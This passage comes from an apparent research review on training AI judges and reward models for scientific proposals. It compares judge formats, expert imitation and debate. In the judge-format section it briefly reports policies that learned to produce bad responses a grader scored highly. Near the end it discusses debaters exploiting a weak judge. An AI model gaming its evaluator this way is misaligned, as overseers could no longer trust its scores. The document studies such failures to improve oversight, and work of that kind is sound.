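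The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place on that benchmark. But thezvi suspects that Sherburn's tasks mostly measure experimental design and that leaked information may have raised Astra's score. Sherburn's test also differs from the comparison of proposals because it lets a model learn from its experiments as it goes.

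Measured outcomes are not always a good standard. *TastyBench* (2025) used how quickly papers gain citations as a proxy for the quality of a research project. Models predicted citation rates badly, but the developers suspect that the measure is flawed.

### Which judge formats train better models

A developer can supply part of an answer key by writing a rubric for each question. In a September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared judge formats on medical and scientific questions with such rubrics. In the usual format, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a critique and then answers true or false. They changed one feature of this format at a time, used two judges to train two small models, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results on four test sets. This gave 16 comparisons for each change.

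| Change to the usual format | Comparisons in which it trained the better model | Effect on the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 in place of true or false | 10 of 16 | Fewer tied scores, but no consistent gain in accuracy |
| Verdict before the critique | 12 of 16, against critique first and no critique | More lenient, and most accurate in 5 of 8 settings |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | More ties, and lower accuracy in 7 of 8 settings |

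Ratings are the clearest case where agreement with the labels failed to predict the training result. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though they lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings where the researchers measured it. Accuracy counts each verdict separately, but training depends on differences in score between responses. If six of eight responses to a question score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and training cannot favour either response in those pairs. A rating can separate two responses that meet the same criterion unequally well, even if the judge is sometimes wrong about whether a response meets it.

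Finer scores help only if the differences reflect quality. When the scores in a group are almost equal, GRPO divides by their spread and so magnifies small differences, including noise. This may be why ratings helped in only three of eight comparisons with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. For the other two changes, accuracy and training results mostly moved together, so an accuracy test still helps in assessing a judge's value for training, but it isn't sufficient.

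The order of critique and verdict mattered mainly for the weaker judge. Giving the verdict first was best or tied for best in all eight of that judge's comparisons, but in only four of the eight with gpt-oss-20b. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a weak judge may write a poor critique and then base its verdict on it. This explanation is incomplete, because giving the verdict first also tended to beat having no critique at all. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so that advantage must come from the altered instructions or from chance.

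If the explanation is right, training a weak judge to copy critiques could make its judgements worse on these tasks, because it would learn to write confident reasons and then follow them to the wrong verdict. However, putting the verdict first weakened error detection. The judge accepted more responses that met a criterion than it did with the usual format, but also more that did not.

All of these results depend on models' judgements. The accuracy labels are majority votes of three models, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the trained models. In the experiments at Meta and Yale, policies learned to produce bad responses that gpt-oss-120b scored highly.

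### What imitation would need

Since experts often disagree, a developer has to choose examples for the quality of their reasoning as well as their verdicts. An explanation shows whether an expert rejected a proposal because it lacked a control group or because they dislike the technique, and only the first reason is worth teaching to a judge.

Hong and colleagues' results on creative writing, where people's explanations trained a better judge than verdicts alone, are some evidence that this works.

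Expert agreement is the other filter. The results from Baig and colleagues suggest keeping examples on which experts are strongly confident and see a wide gap in quality, then confirming them with people who took no part in the discussion. They also recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow fields, because many disagreements came from different expectations about how well a technique would work. They measured the effect of these filters on agreement, but not on a judge trained on the filtered examples.

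A judge trained only on clear cases may become overconfident about close ones. A developer could keep some contested examples and label them with the share of experts on each side, so that the judge learns to answer 60% when experts split three to two. Hiding the experts' names would make it harder for the judge to learn one person's tastes. The final test should use new experts as well as new proposals, because a judge that has learned ten people's tastes will look accurate if the same people supply the test labels.

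### What debate would need

Debate depends on reaching a claim that the judge can check, and the researchers' discussions show how often that might be possible. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a model to help sort the disagreements by cause. The last column gives an assessment of what could settle each kind of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
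|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | The text of the proposal |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A more precise rubric |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% | The earlier paper |
| They expected different experimental results | 23% | An experiment |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | A decision about the weights |
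| Other reasons | 19% | – |

In roughly the first 37% of disagreements, a debate could end in something the judge can read. For instance, a critic might say that an earlier paper already answers the proposal's question and quote the passage. Software could confirm that the quote is genuine, and the judge would then only have to compare the passage with the proposal.

For the 23% that concern experimental results, neither side can show the judge the answer. If the judge has to name a winner, it will probably reward whichever side sounds more certain. Debaters could instead give probabilities, as in prover-estimator debate, and the developer could carry out a random sample of the proposals and reward the debaters for accurate forecasts. If the debaters couldn't predict which proposals the developer would choose, they would have a reason to forecast honestly on all of them. But a single research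 project can take months, so this would produce very little training data.

Arguing will not settle the 21% that concern priorities, because the two sides want different things from research. Before the debate, the developer has to decide how much each criterion counts, for example that importance counts twice as much as novelty. The debaters can then argue about how important or novel the proposal is. The result will depend on the developer's weighting, which the debate does not test.

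Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters only on mathematics and leave writing, matters of taste and open-ended research to future work. To measure success on such tasks, they suggest training with small models and using the verdicts of a stronger judge, not involved in the training, in place of known answers. This would reveal a debater that exploits a weakness in the small judge, unless the stronger judge shares that weakness. They also expect people to design the rules and audit the results. One auditor's opinion of a research proposal is weak evidence, though, because the experts in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with one another only about half the time before any filtering.
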